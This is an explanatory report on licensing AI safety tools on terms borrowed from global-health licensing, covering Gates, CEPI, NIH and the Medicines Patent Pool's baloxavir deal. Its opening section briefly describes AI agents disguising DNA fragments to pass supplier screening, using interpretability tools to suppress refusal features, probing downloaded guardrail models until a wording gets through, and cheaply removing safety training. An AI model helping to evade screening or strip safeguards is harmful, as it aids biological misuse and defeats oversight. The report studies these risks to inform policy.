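# Licensing access to AI safety tools on terms borrowed from global health

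## The tools, the release choices and the parts of a licence

A conditional licence permits the use of something only while the user keeps to stated terms. In global health, such licences let many manufacturers make patented medicines for poorer countries while the patent owners keep their sales in richer ones. People who work on AI safety face a similar access problem with the tools they build to test AI models for dangerous abilities, examine what happens inside them and block harmful output. Many organisations could use these tools well, but a few people could use them to do damage. The owner of such a tool can publish it for everyone or keep it in-house, and a licence modelled on the global health licences is one option between the two.

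### Three kinds of tool

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from biology, built mainly at the non-profit SecureBio. It has three tasks for AI agents, which are models that can run software and search the web. The agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join together, disguises fragments so that they pass the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, and writes a program for a laboratory robot to join the fragments. Each task matches a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence, and software scores the results. The researchers compared eight models with biologists who spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks. Excluding refusals, every model beat the median biologist on every task,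 although Liu and colleagues think the coding format held the biologists back. On the disguise task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.78 out of 1, compared with a mean of 0.22 for the biologists. Three models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused that task every time.

AI companies, the outside evaluators who check their work, and governments all need tests like this, the companies before they release a model. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations in support of the EU's AI Act. Someone with harmful aims could also use a set of hard tasks with automatic scoring to train a model to do them better. Liu and colleagues published their benchmark but left out the prompt for the disguise task. A more ordinary risk is that a developer trains its model on the questions, after which the score measures very little.

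An interpretability tool is software, or a set of trained components, that shows what a model's internal computations represent and sometimes lets a researcher change them. As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder, a common type of interpretability tool, is a small network that re-expresses each list as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large set. Many of these features track a topic or a behaviour, and a researcher can turn one up or down and watch the model's answers change. Academics and evaluators want such tools to find out what a model knows or aims at when its answers do not reveal it. Someone who wants a model without limits could use them to find and suppress the features involved in refusing requests.

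Both uses usually require the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that some interpretability research needs direct access to the weights, which a remote interface does not give. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published the framework jointly.

Safety-tuned weights are model weights trained to refuse harmful requests or to detect harmful text for another system. Qwen3Guard is a detector, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the guardrail models that developers have released as companions to their main models. A small company that cannot afford to build its own filter can put one of these in front of its product, but an attacker can also download the filter and test wordings in private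 until one gets through.

### From closed to open release

Several options lie between closed release, where a tool stays inside the organisation that made it, and open release, where anyone can download it without a check on who they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access to a model. The table below simplifies that range and adds options that depend on who the user is.

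| Option | What the user receives | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed release | Nothing, or only published results | Anything, since no copy has left |
| Hosted access | Use of the tool through a website or programming interface | Monitor use, update safeguards, cut users off |
| Vetted access | Hosted use, including restricted functions, after a check of identity and purpose | The same, and trace misuse to a known person |
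| Gated download | A copy of the files, after a check and acceptance of terms | Enforce the terms; it cannot retrieve copies |
| Open release | A copy of the files, with no check | Enforce any terms against people it can identify; it cannot retrieve copies |

One owner can use several of these release choices at once. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, and lets people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation download the weights. Carter and Butchello (2026) give this example in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. They sort AI tools for biology into four levels of risk and would release only the lowest level fully and openly. Users of higher-risk tools would have to show that they are legitimate.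 A developer who hosts a tool instead of handing over the files could apply the looser check for a lower level of risk, so hosting can widen access as well as narrow it.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns that hosting may put enforcement in one company's hands and expose users' prompts and results to that company. Vetting users also requires systems that hardly exist yet in some fields. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for how models should refuse biological questions, recommends that some dual-use content go only to verified scientists with institutional oversight. It adds that neighbouring fields verify users by institution, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity.

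Advocates of open release value the scrutiny it allows. Tse and colleagues argue that outsiders who have a copy of a model can look for bugs and biases and compare the developer's claims with how the model behaves. Other scientists can repeat the work and build on it even if they can't afford to start from scratch, and defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines. Open release also helps safeguards spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open weights distribute power and reduce single points of failure. There is also an economic argument. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, defines a public good as one that is available to all and that people can use without leaving less for others. A test or a filter has the second property, so turning a user away saves the owner almost nothing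 and loses whatever good that user would have done. Closed release can hamper cooperation even among experts. NTI's (2026) project overview for a working group on biological evaluations rules out any exchange of benchmark content, evaluation data, source code or weights, so members can compare only published taxonomies and threat models.

Advocates of restriction argue that tools can be misused and that an owner can open a closed tool later but cannot reverse a release. Open-weight models have "no undo button", in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Hosting sites can delete the files, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier for casual misusers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. The safeguards inside released weights are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who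 undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. They conclude that we can learn little about altered versions of a model from a safety evaluation of the original. The owner also cannot make anyone install a repair. A common reply is that each release adds little to what is already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes this "marginal risk" argument seriously, and warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

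Most of this argument concerns general-purpose models and applies only partly to safety tools. A filter is far less dangerous than the model it guards. An evaluation loses value when it is published, even if no one misuses it, because its questions end up in training data. Open release also does not guarantee access. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes a system that is available from one that the people who need it can use, and a download is of little use to a university without the computers to run it.

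Developers can release some parts of a tool and withhold others. Liu and colleagues withheld one prompt and judged that the benefits of publishing the rest outweighed the risks. Carter and Butchello consider a model's code, training data and weights separately, because code alone may be enough for a journal's reviewers, while releasing the weights gives others the model's full capability. Developers can also stagger releases. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing papers first, then offering hosted access, and releasing weights and guardrails only once developers better understand the system's safety.

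### What the law protects and what a licence adds

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the country that granted the patent, generally for 20 years from the application. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. Copyright covers the form of a work, such as the wording of test questions or the source code of a program, but not the underlying ideas, so a rival may write new code for the same method. It arises without any application. It is doubtful whether copyright covers model weights at all. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can sue for theft or breach of confidence, but cannot sue a competitor who works out the same thing independently, and the protection ends once the secret is public. A contract protects whatever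 the parties agree on, but as a rule it binds only them.

A single tool can involve several kinds of legal rights. In a private evaluation, copyright may cover the questions, the hidden answers may be trade secrets, somebody may hold a patent on the scoring method, and the laboratory that takes the test signs a contract.

A licence permits something that the owner of one of these rights could otherwise forbid, and the owner can attach conditions to it. If a user breaks the conditions, what the owner can do depends on the underlying right. An owner with a patent or copyright can treat the user as an infringer, and can also act against strangers who obtained the material without permission. An owner with only a contract can sue the person who signed it, but will usually have no claim against anyone that person sent the file to.

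The Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) shows how such a licence divides into parts. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech announced it in April 2026, and its members license patents to one another. In *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, Scherer (2026) counted nine members with more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. The law firm CMS summarises the terms in *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). Most of the examples below come from SAIL, and the rest come from medicines and from SecureBio's rules for its tests.

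| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor | Who gives permission | Each SAIL member, to the other members |
| Object | What the permission covers | In SAIL, patents; users must deal with copyright separately |
| Licensee | Who may use it, and whether they may pass it on | SAIL members only, with no right to sublicense or transfer |
| Territory | Where | Worldwide for SAIL; a list of countries for many medicines |
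| Field of use | For what purposes | AI foundation models and enabling software, but not hardware or user applications |
| Price | What the licensee pays | No royalties in SAIL, but $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies |
| Duties | What the licensee must do or avoid | AI companies may not train models on SecureBio's tests |
| Termination | When permission ends, and what happens then | A host can close an account; the owner of downloaded files can only demand that the user delete them |

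### The borrowed idea and its nearest precedents

AI safety might borrow from global health the practice of separating markets and users, charging or restricting each differently, and letting an intermediary administer the terms. *Patent pooling in public health* (Burrone, 2019) describes the health version as licensing patents on "access-oriented terms" so that several third parties can develop or supply a product in a given area. The intermediary is usually the Medicines Patent Pool, a non-profit. According to its *Licensing for Public Health*, it negotiates with patent owners and licenses many manufacturers to supply a defined set of developing countries, sometimes for a royalty. For AI safety tools, the terms might differ by type of user as well as by country. A large developer could pay for an evaluation that a university receives free, and a government laboratory could receive files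 that a start-up may use only through a hosted service.

No organisation appears to run such a licence for AI safety tools as of December 2026. SAIL has a similar form, but it exists to spare its members patent disputes and has no programme for outsiders who cannot pay. SecureBio comes closer because it licenses actual safety tools. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report that it has begun "licensing evaluations to multiple frontier labs", which they present as more durable than one-off projects. Under its published conditions, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private, withholds the answers to others, reports only summary scores so that developers cannot tune a model to particular questions, and reserves the right to decline an evaluation where protections against harmful use are inadequate. But it is a single owner dealing with large customers, without an intermediary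 or a pool of tools from several sources.

Other precedents each supply one part of such a licence. CAIS and SecureBio share a collection of biology papers used to test "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model, only with researchers who name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to pass the collection on (request form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*). Carter and Butchello report that Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science went further and set up tiered access to the sensitive data and tools from a study of DNA-order screening. An outside body helps to manage that access, but only for one study. The RAIL Initiative promotes licences that attach use restrictions to AI models and software. Such a licence can accompany an open download, but the owner then doesn't learn who has accepted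 it.

Several related schemes have been proposed. Vendrov and Kozak's *A Viral License for AI Safety* proposed a licence modelled on free-software licences, whose terms pass to everyone who builds on the code. It would have spread requirements for audits and for checking a model before release. *How to troll for good* presents a scheme by Schmit, Doerr and Wagner that combines this kind of licence with the enforcement methods of "patent trolls", firms that make their money by asserting patents. A report published by the Japan Patent Office explores pools of complementary AI patents as a way to help companies adopt safety standards. None of these proposals divides users into groups, as the health licences divide countries.

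The case for conditional licences on AI safety tools rests on an analogy with medicine licensing that still needs testing. The Medicines Patent Pool's licensees ship physical goods that customs officers can inspect and factories must keep producing. A user who has downloaded model weights can copy them abroad in minutes and no longer needs the supplier.

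## Access conditions in health research grants

A research funder can make a licence a condition of funding, before anyone knows what the result will be worth, whereas anyone who wants a licence to a finished medicine has to persuade its owner. The Gates Foundation and the vaccine funder CEPI set such conditions, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets access terms when it licenses its own patents. The Gates Foundation's wording already covers software and data, so a funder of AI safety tools could in principle copy it.

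### The Gates Foundation's standard clauses

The Gates Foundation's *Humanitarian License Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) sets out two standard clauses. The Global Access commitment governs what the grantee does with the results. The humanitarian licence gives the foundation its own right to use them and pass them on.

Global Access requires the grantee to share the knowledge gained from the project promptly and broadly. The grantee must also make the results available "at an affordable price" to people most in need in developing countries or, for projects in the United States, in support of schools and public libraries. The clause puts no figure on "affordable", and the duty continues after the grant ends. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global Access Statement*, grantees must impose the same commitments on every sub-grantee and subcontractor. The foundation may also ask for a written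 strategy covering pricing, manufacturing and any rights that outsiders hold.

The humanitarian licence covers "funded developments" and "background technology". Funded developments are whatever results from the project, including software, data, inventions and improvements to existing technology. Background technology is anything the project uses that the grantee or someone else created before or outside it. Background technology counts as "essential" if it meets two tests. The grantee must own, control or have developed it, or hold it under a licence that allows sublicences. It must also form part of a funded development or be reasonably necessary for using one. For example, if a university designs a vaccine around a delivery particle that it patented years earlier, a manufacturer needs permission to make the particle as well as the vaccine.

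For both groups, the foundation receives a licence that is "nonexclusive, perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free, fully paid up, sublicensable". The foundation may make, use, sell, import, copy, distribute and adapt the material, and may pass those rights to a manufacturer of its choice, but only "for the purpose of achieving Global Access". The grantee must also hand over the material on request, which matters when the useful part is a cell line or source code that nobody could reconstruct from a patent.

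Because the licence is nonexclusive, the grantee still owns its work. It may patent the results, sell them and charge other companies royalties, as long as it meets its access commitments. A company can therefore earn money in rich countries while the foundation keeps a way to supply poor ones. The grantee may also sell the patent or license it exclusively, but it has to ensure that the foundation's licence remains in force. If it doesn't write this into the sale, it breaches the grant agreement, and national law determines whether the licence still binds the buyer.

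The licence requirement is somewhat flexible. A grantee that cannot sublicense someone else's technology must report the problem, and the foundation will probably expect it to find a substitute or negotiate for the rights. If a grantee shows that Global Access would work better without the licence, both sides must try in good faith to change or end it. The foundation also does not demand a humanitarian licence in every grant; its policy lists the licence among the things it may require.

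### CEPI's right to take over a project

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) negotiates each contract separately, but its *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) describes the usual components. CEPI increasingly tries to cap the price for low- and middle-income countries at the cost of production plus a percentage, and where possible it obtains the right to audit that cost. Many of its early contracts require a reserve of 100,000 to 200,000 doses once a vaccine has completed mid-stage trials, for further trials or an outbreak.

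CEPI's strongest term is the "public health licence". In the contract wording collected in Law Insider's *Public Health Licence*, this licence is worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable, like the Gates licence, but CEPI may use it only if certain events occur. CEPI describes it as a last resort for when a partner fails to perform or an outbreak requires action. *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access* reports that CEPI's larger COVID-19 contracts allowed it to assign the work to another party if the first one broke its commitments.

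A takeover also requires access to the developer's older technology. CEPI's *Annex A*, from its chikungunya vaccine contract with the company Valneva, extends the licence to all rights the company controls that relate to developing, making or selling the product, except those that the company's other contracts forbid it to grant.

Large companies, and companies whose technology underlies many vaccines, resist these takeover rights. CEPI also acknowledges that the rights are hard to use if money is short or the developer carries on without CEPI. Some newer contracts therefore give CEPI the first right to fund the next stage. The O'Neill Institute's *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's Chikungunya Partnership Agreements* (2025), which CEPI commissioned in 2024, examined four contracts and found that they defined "outbreak" differently, although CEPI's discretion to declare an "increased outbreak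 preparation need" made the differences less important. One contract seemed to let the developer seek a court order when CEPI used its licence, which could stall a takeover during an emergency. The reviewers credit CEPI with a direct role in bringing the first chikungunya vaccine to market in 2023, which is evidence for its funding and planning but is little evidence of whether the takeover right would work.

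CEPI now attaches biosecurity conditions as well. Its first biosecurity policy, introduced in its *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, sets expectations for funded researchers in nine areas. A named biosecurity manager confirms on a CEPI form (CEPI, 2026) that the project uses a suitable supplier of synthetic DNA. Projects that use or develop AI tools to predict or modify viral sequences must also complete an AI risk form.

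CEPI plans to combine access and screening in its AI platform for vaccine development, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe tiers of access, with stricter identity checks for riskier data and tools. They want CEPI to set clear criteria in advance so that responsible users anywhere in the world can qualify. Technical development has just begun, so nobody yet knows whether the checks will turn away legitimate users in countries with fewer well-known institutions.

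### Access plans at the NIH

The NIH licenses companies to use patented inventions made by its own scientists and owned by the US government. For licence applications from 1 October 2025, NIH (2025) requires an access plan from any company that wants to commercialise such an invention as a drug, vaccine or medical device. The plan describes the product, the likely patients and the company's strategy for making the product affordable, available, acceptable and sustainable, as far as is "commercially reasonable". It must address the US population and can include poorer countries where relevant. Once the NIH approves the plan, it becomes part of the licence. The company must supply a version of the plan for publication within three months of the product's regulatory approval.

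If a company breaks its commitments, the NIH first asks it to correct the problem. The NIH can then narrow the permitted uses, remove exclusivity, demand a further royalty or end the licence. The Gates Foundation gets a right to supply the product through someone else, whereas the NIH relies on the company's commitments and these penalties. The company drafts its own commitments, and the NIH can waive the requirement to make them in exceptional cases.

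In 1989 the NIH began to require a reasonable relationship between a product's price and the public's contribution to the research. According to the online magazine Think Global Health, it dropped this requirement in 1995 after concluding that the requirement drove companies away. An access plan guarantees less than the NIH's pricing rule did, but it is easier for a company to accept.

The rule does not cover patents that universities and companies obtain through NIH grants. The NIH's *FAQs* also exclude licences for unpatented software. An AI evaluation made up of unpatented questions and code would therefore fall outside the rule even if the NIH extended it beyond medical products.

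Other governments reserve rights for themselves. *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a survey by the non-profit drug developer DNDi, gives several examples. South African law gives the state a royalty-free right to use publicly funded inventions for "health, security and emergency needs". In the Philippines, a funding agency can take ownership in an emergency or for national security, and must return it when the need ends. An Indian biotechnology funder's template closely follows the Gates definition of access. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO member states adopted in May 2025, would require its parties to have policies on access terms in publicly funded research on pandemic products. DNDi warns that gaps remain in how funders apply and enforce such terms.

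### Applying the Gates clause to a biology evaluation

Suppose a funder uses the Gates wording in a grant for a dangerous-capability evaluation. A laboratory writes 200 biology tasks for an AI agent. The tasks run on the laboratory's private software, which gives the agent its tools, records what it does and scores the result. The software calls a commercial DNA-analysis package whose licence forbids sublicensing.

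| Item | Status under the clause | What the funder receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, answers and scoring rules | Funded developments | A full licence, and copies on request |
| Improvements to the private software during the project | Funded developments | A full licence, and copies on request |
| The older private software | Essential background technology, since the tasks cannot run without it | A licence and copies, but only for use with the funded work |
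| The DNA-analysis package | Background technology that the laboratory cannot sublicense | No rights; the laboratory must report the gap |
| An editing program used only to draft the tasks | Background technology, but not essential | No rights |

The grant may cover more of the laboratory's private software than the laboratory expects. The laboratory keeps ownership and can still charge AI companies for tests. But the funder is allowed to copy and adapt the older software, so offering a hosted version would probably not meet the laboratory's duty. A laboratory that wants to keep its source code secret would have to negotiate that before signing, or build the new tasks so that they also run on public software.

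With these rights, the funder could supply a government testing laboratory in India or a university in Nigeria without asking the original laboratory again. It could also pay another organisation to maintain the evaluation if the laboratory closed. But the standard definition of beneficiaries fits evaluations poorly. People in need use a medicine directly, whereas testers and AI developers are the ones who use an evaluation directly, and the people it protects could live anywhere. The British government's AI testers would have a weak claim under a clause written for developing countries, even though their work might help prevent a pandemic in those countries. An AI safety funder would have to rewrite the definition to name the organisations it wants to equip.

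The clause also does not require the funder to check a recipient's identity or purpose, and it does not stop recipients from training models on the tasks or sharing the answers. The funder could add such checks and restrictions to its sublicences, since nothing obliges it to supply everyone who asks. But the laboratory, which probably understands the hazards best, would have no veto. The duty to share knowledge "promptly and broadly" also encourages publication. The laboratory could argue that this duty covers only its methods and overall findings, not the tasks themselves, but the clause makes no exception for hazardous information.

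An irrevocable licence makes sense for a medicine because manufacturers are reluctant to invest in production if the patent owner can cancel their permission, and regulators can withdraw a medicine that proves dangerous. Evaluations have no comparable regulator. If the laboratory later discovers that its tasks and automatic scoring are effective for training a model to design pathogens, it cannot cancel the funder's licence. It can ask for a change, but the stated ground is that access would work better without the licence, which does not cover danger.

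A licence that the laboratory could cancel at will would create the opposite problem, because the laboratory might withdraw the evaluation from a tester whose published results embarrassed a paying customer. CEPI's approach offers a compromise, in which the funder holds a permanent right but can use it only in specified circumstances, such as when the laboratory closes or refuses a qualified tester. The contract could separately allow either side to suspend supply after evidence of misuse. The parties would need to agree on definitions of "qualified" and "misuse" in advance, as with CEPI's outbreak definitions.

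### Health-access terms for AI products

Health organisations have started to apply their licensing ideas to AI. The World Intellectual Property Organization wrote its guide *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP* (2026) with the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, for people who develop and sell health AI. Its licensing chapter, *Commercialization pathways*, suggests that owners can license the same technology separately by medical use, region or type of market. Licences could require lower prices in poorer countries or allow royalty-free use in specified humanitarian settings. Owners could also set different terms for the algorithm, the training data and the software.

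The guide recommends that owners host the model themselves, so they can serve many health systems while keeping the model and data secret. Poorer systems could pay less for the same service, although they would depend on internet connections and on the owner continuing to run it. An owner of AI safety tools might want a similar arrangement, but the chapter presents hosting as protection against competitors who might copy the technology and does not propose checking whether users are dangerous. It also offers options rather than template clauses, so a funder would still have to write the contract.

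In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a partnership with the Gates Foundation, in which the two would commit $200 million over four years in grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's Claude models. They plan to release some of the resulting tools as "public goods", including benchmarks and datasets for school tutoring and farming. The announcement does not specify a licence for these tools or whether the foundation's Global Access terms apply to them. The benchmarks measure how well AI helps a pupil or a farmer, so publishing them carries little risk of misuse. Claude itself remains a hosted product, which partners use through credits or at a discount.

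### What funders of AI safety research require

As of December 2026, no funder of AI safety research appears to have published a standard clause like the Gates humanitarian licence. The nearest published grant conditions come from health and biosecurity organisations and concern misuse. Wellcome, a British health charity, applies its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* to all research it funds, including AI research that could pose biological risks. NTI (2026) advises funders to review shortlisted proposals for biosecurity risks and to write compliance duties into the funding agreement. Such conditions help a funder decide whether the work is safe to support and how researchers should carry it out, but they do not give other laboratories any right to use the results.

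An AI safety funder would therefore have to combine an access clause from one kind of contract with misuse conditions from another. A university or small non-profit that needs the grant may accept both, but a large AI company can refuse because it can pay for its own evaluations. An outside organisation would need to negotiate a voluntary licence to obtain tools that such a company already owns.

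## How a patent pool licenses a medicine

Roche, a Swiss drug company, was already selling baloxavir marboxil when it began negotiating with the Medicines Patent Pool in 2025, so the pool had no grant conditions to rely on. Baloxavir treats influenza with a single dose and works differently from oseltamivir, the standard drug. The May 2026 contracts set out each step between the patent owner and the patient, and most of their clauses could have a counterpart for AI safety tools.

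### Two contracts

Unitaid, which funds global health programmes, founded the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010 and is still its main funder, according to the pool's *MPP and Roche sign licence agreement to expand access to influenza treatment* (2026). Menghaney and Baker (2026), in *MPP–Roche Voluntary Licence*, count 23 patent owners that have granted licences to the pool and 93 manufacturers and developers that have taken sublicences from it.

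Roche's contract with the Medicines Patent Pool, the "head licence" of 8 May 2026, lets the pool license Roche's patents and technical information to others. Each manufacturer then signs a sublicence with the pool, using the template in the pool's *Licence Agreement* (2026). Roche does not sign the sublicences but can enforce them directly against a manufacturer. A pool for AI safety tools could also sign one contract with each owner and offer a standard sublicence, so a university would not have to negotiate with every AI company separately.

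Before the pool signed, its Expert Advisory Group considered whether the deal complied with the pool's statutes and whether it offered "sufficient added value" over the existing situation. The group concluded that it did both (Medicines Patent Pool, 2026), and the Governance Board agreed two days later (Medicines Patent Pool, *Chair's Summary*, 2026). Reviewers of an AI licence would also have to consider what a malicious user could do with the tool.

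### Where manufacturers may make and sell the drug

The sublicence is non-exclusive and allows a manufacturer to make baloxavir anywhere in the world for use in 129 countries. The field of use is any treatment that US or EU regulators have approved, so it grows if they approve new ones. An AI licence could define the field as testing and research, and exclude training a model on the test questions.

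The 129 countries are all those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, except China and North Korea. Roche keeps most of the richer markets for itself. In the United States, its subsidiary Genentech charges patients who pay cash $50 (BioSpace, *Roche licensing pact clears generic drugmakers to manufacture antiviral flu drug*). Menghaney and Baker call China's exclusion the most significant gap and think the motive was probably commercial. They suspect that North Korea was excluded because of sanctions. The pool's advisers want Roche to consider adding China later. A licence for AI tools would list eligible organisations instead of countries. Excluding China for commercial reasons would leave out developers such as Z.AI, whose models also need testing.

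Patents are national, and the contract lets a manufacturer sell in any country where it would infringe no patent, even if that country is not on the list. The manufacturer may also sell under a compulsory licence, which a government issues without the patent owner's consent. Menghaney and Baker name 30 high-income countries and territories, most of them small islands, where Roche appears to have no patents, although some of these need further checking. An AI licence should likewise leave people free to use questions that are already public, or to write their own code for a published method.

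The pool can add countries without asking the manufacturers, provided Roche approves. It can remove an EU candidate country if baloxavir sold there might move freely into the EU's single market. An AI pool could remove an organisation in the same way, but it could not remove the copies that organisation had already downloaded.

### Choosing the manufacturers

Manufacturers applied through an online form, and the pool named eleven in September 2026. *MPP Signs Multiple Regional Agreements To Expand Access To Flu Antiviral Medicine* (Santos, 2026) divides them into four global suppliers and seven regional ones. Two of the global suppliers are Indian and two are Chinese. The licence lets the Chinese companies make the drug in China and export it, but not sell it there. The regional manufacturers are in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Uganda, Ukraine and Vietnam.

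The contract sets no maximum number of manufacturers. Under the terms in the Medicines Patent Pool's *baloxavir marboxil*, an applicant must show that it is willing and able to make the drug to the required quality and supply it widely on terms that promote access. It must also pass sanctions and export-control checks. Local and regional companies can qualify on "potential" capacity, and the pool may favour a wide geographical spread. Its advisers expect that some of these companies could stay relatively dormant until a pandemic, while established manufacturers serve the seasonal market. An AI pool might similarly admit a new government testing laboratory that has qualified staff but has not yet run a hazardous test.

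Roche must approve each choice, but it can consider only the published criteria and may not unreasonably refuse or delay. The owner of an AI tool would need a similar veto for security reasons, with similar limits so that it could not shut out its critics.

The pool can end a sublicence on 30 days' notice if the manufacturer falls well short of the projections in its application for countries served, resources committed or quantities supplied. It can also end the sublicence immediately if control of the company changes significantly. An AI pool would want both powers, the second because a company being tested might buy the laboratory that tests it.

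### Know-how and reference tablets

A patent describes an invention, but a factory also has to know such things as how long the tablets keep and which impurities to look for. Roche therefore provides a data package to any sublicensee that asks for one. The package must contain enough information to make both the active ingredient and the finished tablets on a commercial scale. At a minimum it covers:

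- the formula and composition
- the manufacturing processes and specifications
- stability data
- evidence that the laboratory test methods are reliable
- a discussion of impurities

The manufacturer does the remaining work itself. Masaba (2026), in *Quality Chemicals to venture into flu drug manufacture*, reports that Uganda's QCIL will handle its own formulation, production and regulatory filings. For an AI evaluation, the counterpart would be a technical support package with the source code, set-up instructions, records of earlier runs and a list of known faults.

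A generic manufacturer usually has to show that its copy of a medicine delivers the drug into the body as the original does, so it needs samples of the original. Roche gives each sublicensee up to 100 tablets of 40 mg and 550 tablets of 80 mg, free of charge, for these comparisons and for laboratory research. Menghaney and Baker regard the free tablets as an advance on earlier pool licences. The owner of an AI safety test could supply reference results, such as a freely available model's scores, so that a laboratory could check its copy of the test against them.

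Some countries also prevent a generic manufacturer from relying on the original company's trial data for several years, even when no patent is in force. Roche waives these protections wherever they would stop a sublicensee from making or selling the drug for the listed countries. The owner of an AI tool could likewise promise not to use another right, such as copyright in the manual, to block a use that the licence allows.

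### Approval and responsibility for the product

Each manufacturer has 36 months from signing to submit a complete application to at least one suitable regulator or to the World Health Organization's (WHO) prequalification programme, which checks medicines for international buyers. If a manufacturer misses the deadline, the pool can end the sublicence and look for another manufacturer. The pool can also extend or waive the deadline, and may do so for a regional company. An AI licence could set a deadline for putting a tool into service. The deadline would probably be a matter of months, because a test can become outdated quickly.

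The manufacturer can't normally sell in a country until that country's regulator approves the product. The product also needs approval from the WHO or a recognised strict regulator, with allowances for emergency authorisations. A generic can meet a strict standard, since the US FDA (2026) approved a first generic baloxavir on 17 June, three months before the pool named its manufacturers. An AI pool would have no such regulator to rely on, so it would have to check each installation itself or hire someone to do so.

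After approval, the manufacturer must monitor and report side effects. These duties are more detailed than in earlier pool licences, and the advisers asked whether they might deter applicants. The advisers concluded that the burden was reasonable because the main duties require no more than local law does. AI licensees could have a similar duty to report leaks, misuse and wrong results from a tool.

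The manufacturer must also compensate Roche and the pool for most legal claims that arise from its products, and it needs at least $10 million of product liability insurance. A university laboratory could rarely accept such terms for an AI tool, so an AI pool might have to buy insurance for its smaller licensees.

### Royalties

Manufacturers pay royalties to Roche every quarter. The rate depends on how the World Bank classes the country at the time of sale:

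- 0% in low-income countries
- 5% in lower-middle-income countries
- 10% in upper-middle-income countries
- 40% in any high-income country that comes within the territory

The royalty is a percentage of net sales, which exclude sales taxes, freight, insurance and rejected goods. A manufacturer owes no royalty on sales in a country where no relevant patent is in force.

Suppose a manufacturer has net sales of $9 million in one year. It sells $2 million in low-income countries, $4 million in lower-middle-income countries and $3 million in upper-middle-income countries. Of the $4 million, $1 million comes from countries without a patent.

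| Country group | Net sales | Sales subject to a royalty | Rate | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | $2 million | None | 0% | $0 |
| Lower-middle-income | $4 million | $3 million | 5% | $150,000 |
| Upper-middle-income | $3 million | $3 million | 10% | $300,000 |
| Total | $9 million | $6 million | | $450,000 |

The manufacturer pays Roche 5% of its total sales. If the World Bank moved an upper-middle-income country with $1 million of these sales into the high-income group, the royalty there would rise from $100,000 to $400,000.

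Few countries on the list currently produce royalties. Menghaney and Baker found granted patents in only 16 of the 129, including Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa, and pending applications in Thailand and Iran. None of the 16 is a low-income country, so the 0% rate does not currently reduce Roche's income. The licence still matters for patients in countries without a patent, because Roche has patents in India and China, and a company there would generally need its permission to make the drug for export.

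To support these calculations, manufacturers report their sales each quarter by product, country, month and purchaser. Roche and the pool can each send an accountant to examine the records up to twice a year. An AI pool could base fees on each licensee's budget or revenue, and for a hosted tool it could count test runs automatically.

### Improvements and expiry

If the Ugandan manufacturer found a cheaper way to make the tablets, it would have to explain the method in full to Roche and the pool. It would also have to give Roche, the pool and the Japanese co-developer Shionogi a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use it. Lawyers call this a licence-back or grant-back. The manufacturer could still use the method and license it to others.

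The pool must negotiate permission from the company that made an improvement before passing it on to the other ten manufacturers, but Roche can use it at once and share it with its own contract manufacturers. An AI licence could require laboratories to report wrong answers in a test or ways to cheat its scoring, but it should let the pool send the corrections to every licensee. Otherwise, licensees would go on publishing unreliable results.

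The sublicence lasts until the last patent in the territory expires. The main patents expire between 2030 and 2036, but later patents on details such as the formulation may last until 2039 in some countries. The advisers worried that these later patents could prolong the licence conditions, but were reassured because a manufacturer can leave on 30 days' notice and owes no royalty where it infringes no patent. When the sublicence expires, manufacturers keep the right to use Roche's know-how for free. Restrictions on a hazardous AI tool should last as long as the hazard, which is unrelated to the term of a patent or copyright.

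### The health-emergency clause

The head licence has a clause for influenza emergencies. It takes effect if the WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, or if a regional body such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention makes an equivalent declaration. Roche and the pool can also use it at any time if both see a pandemic risk.

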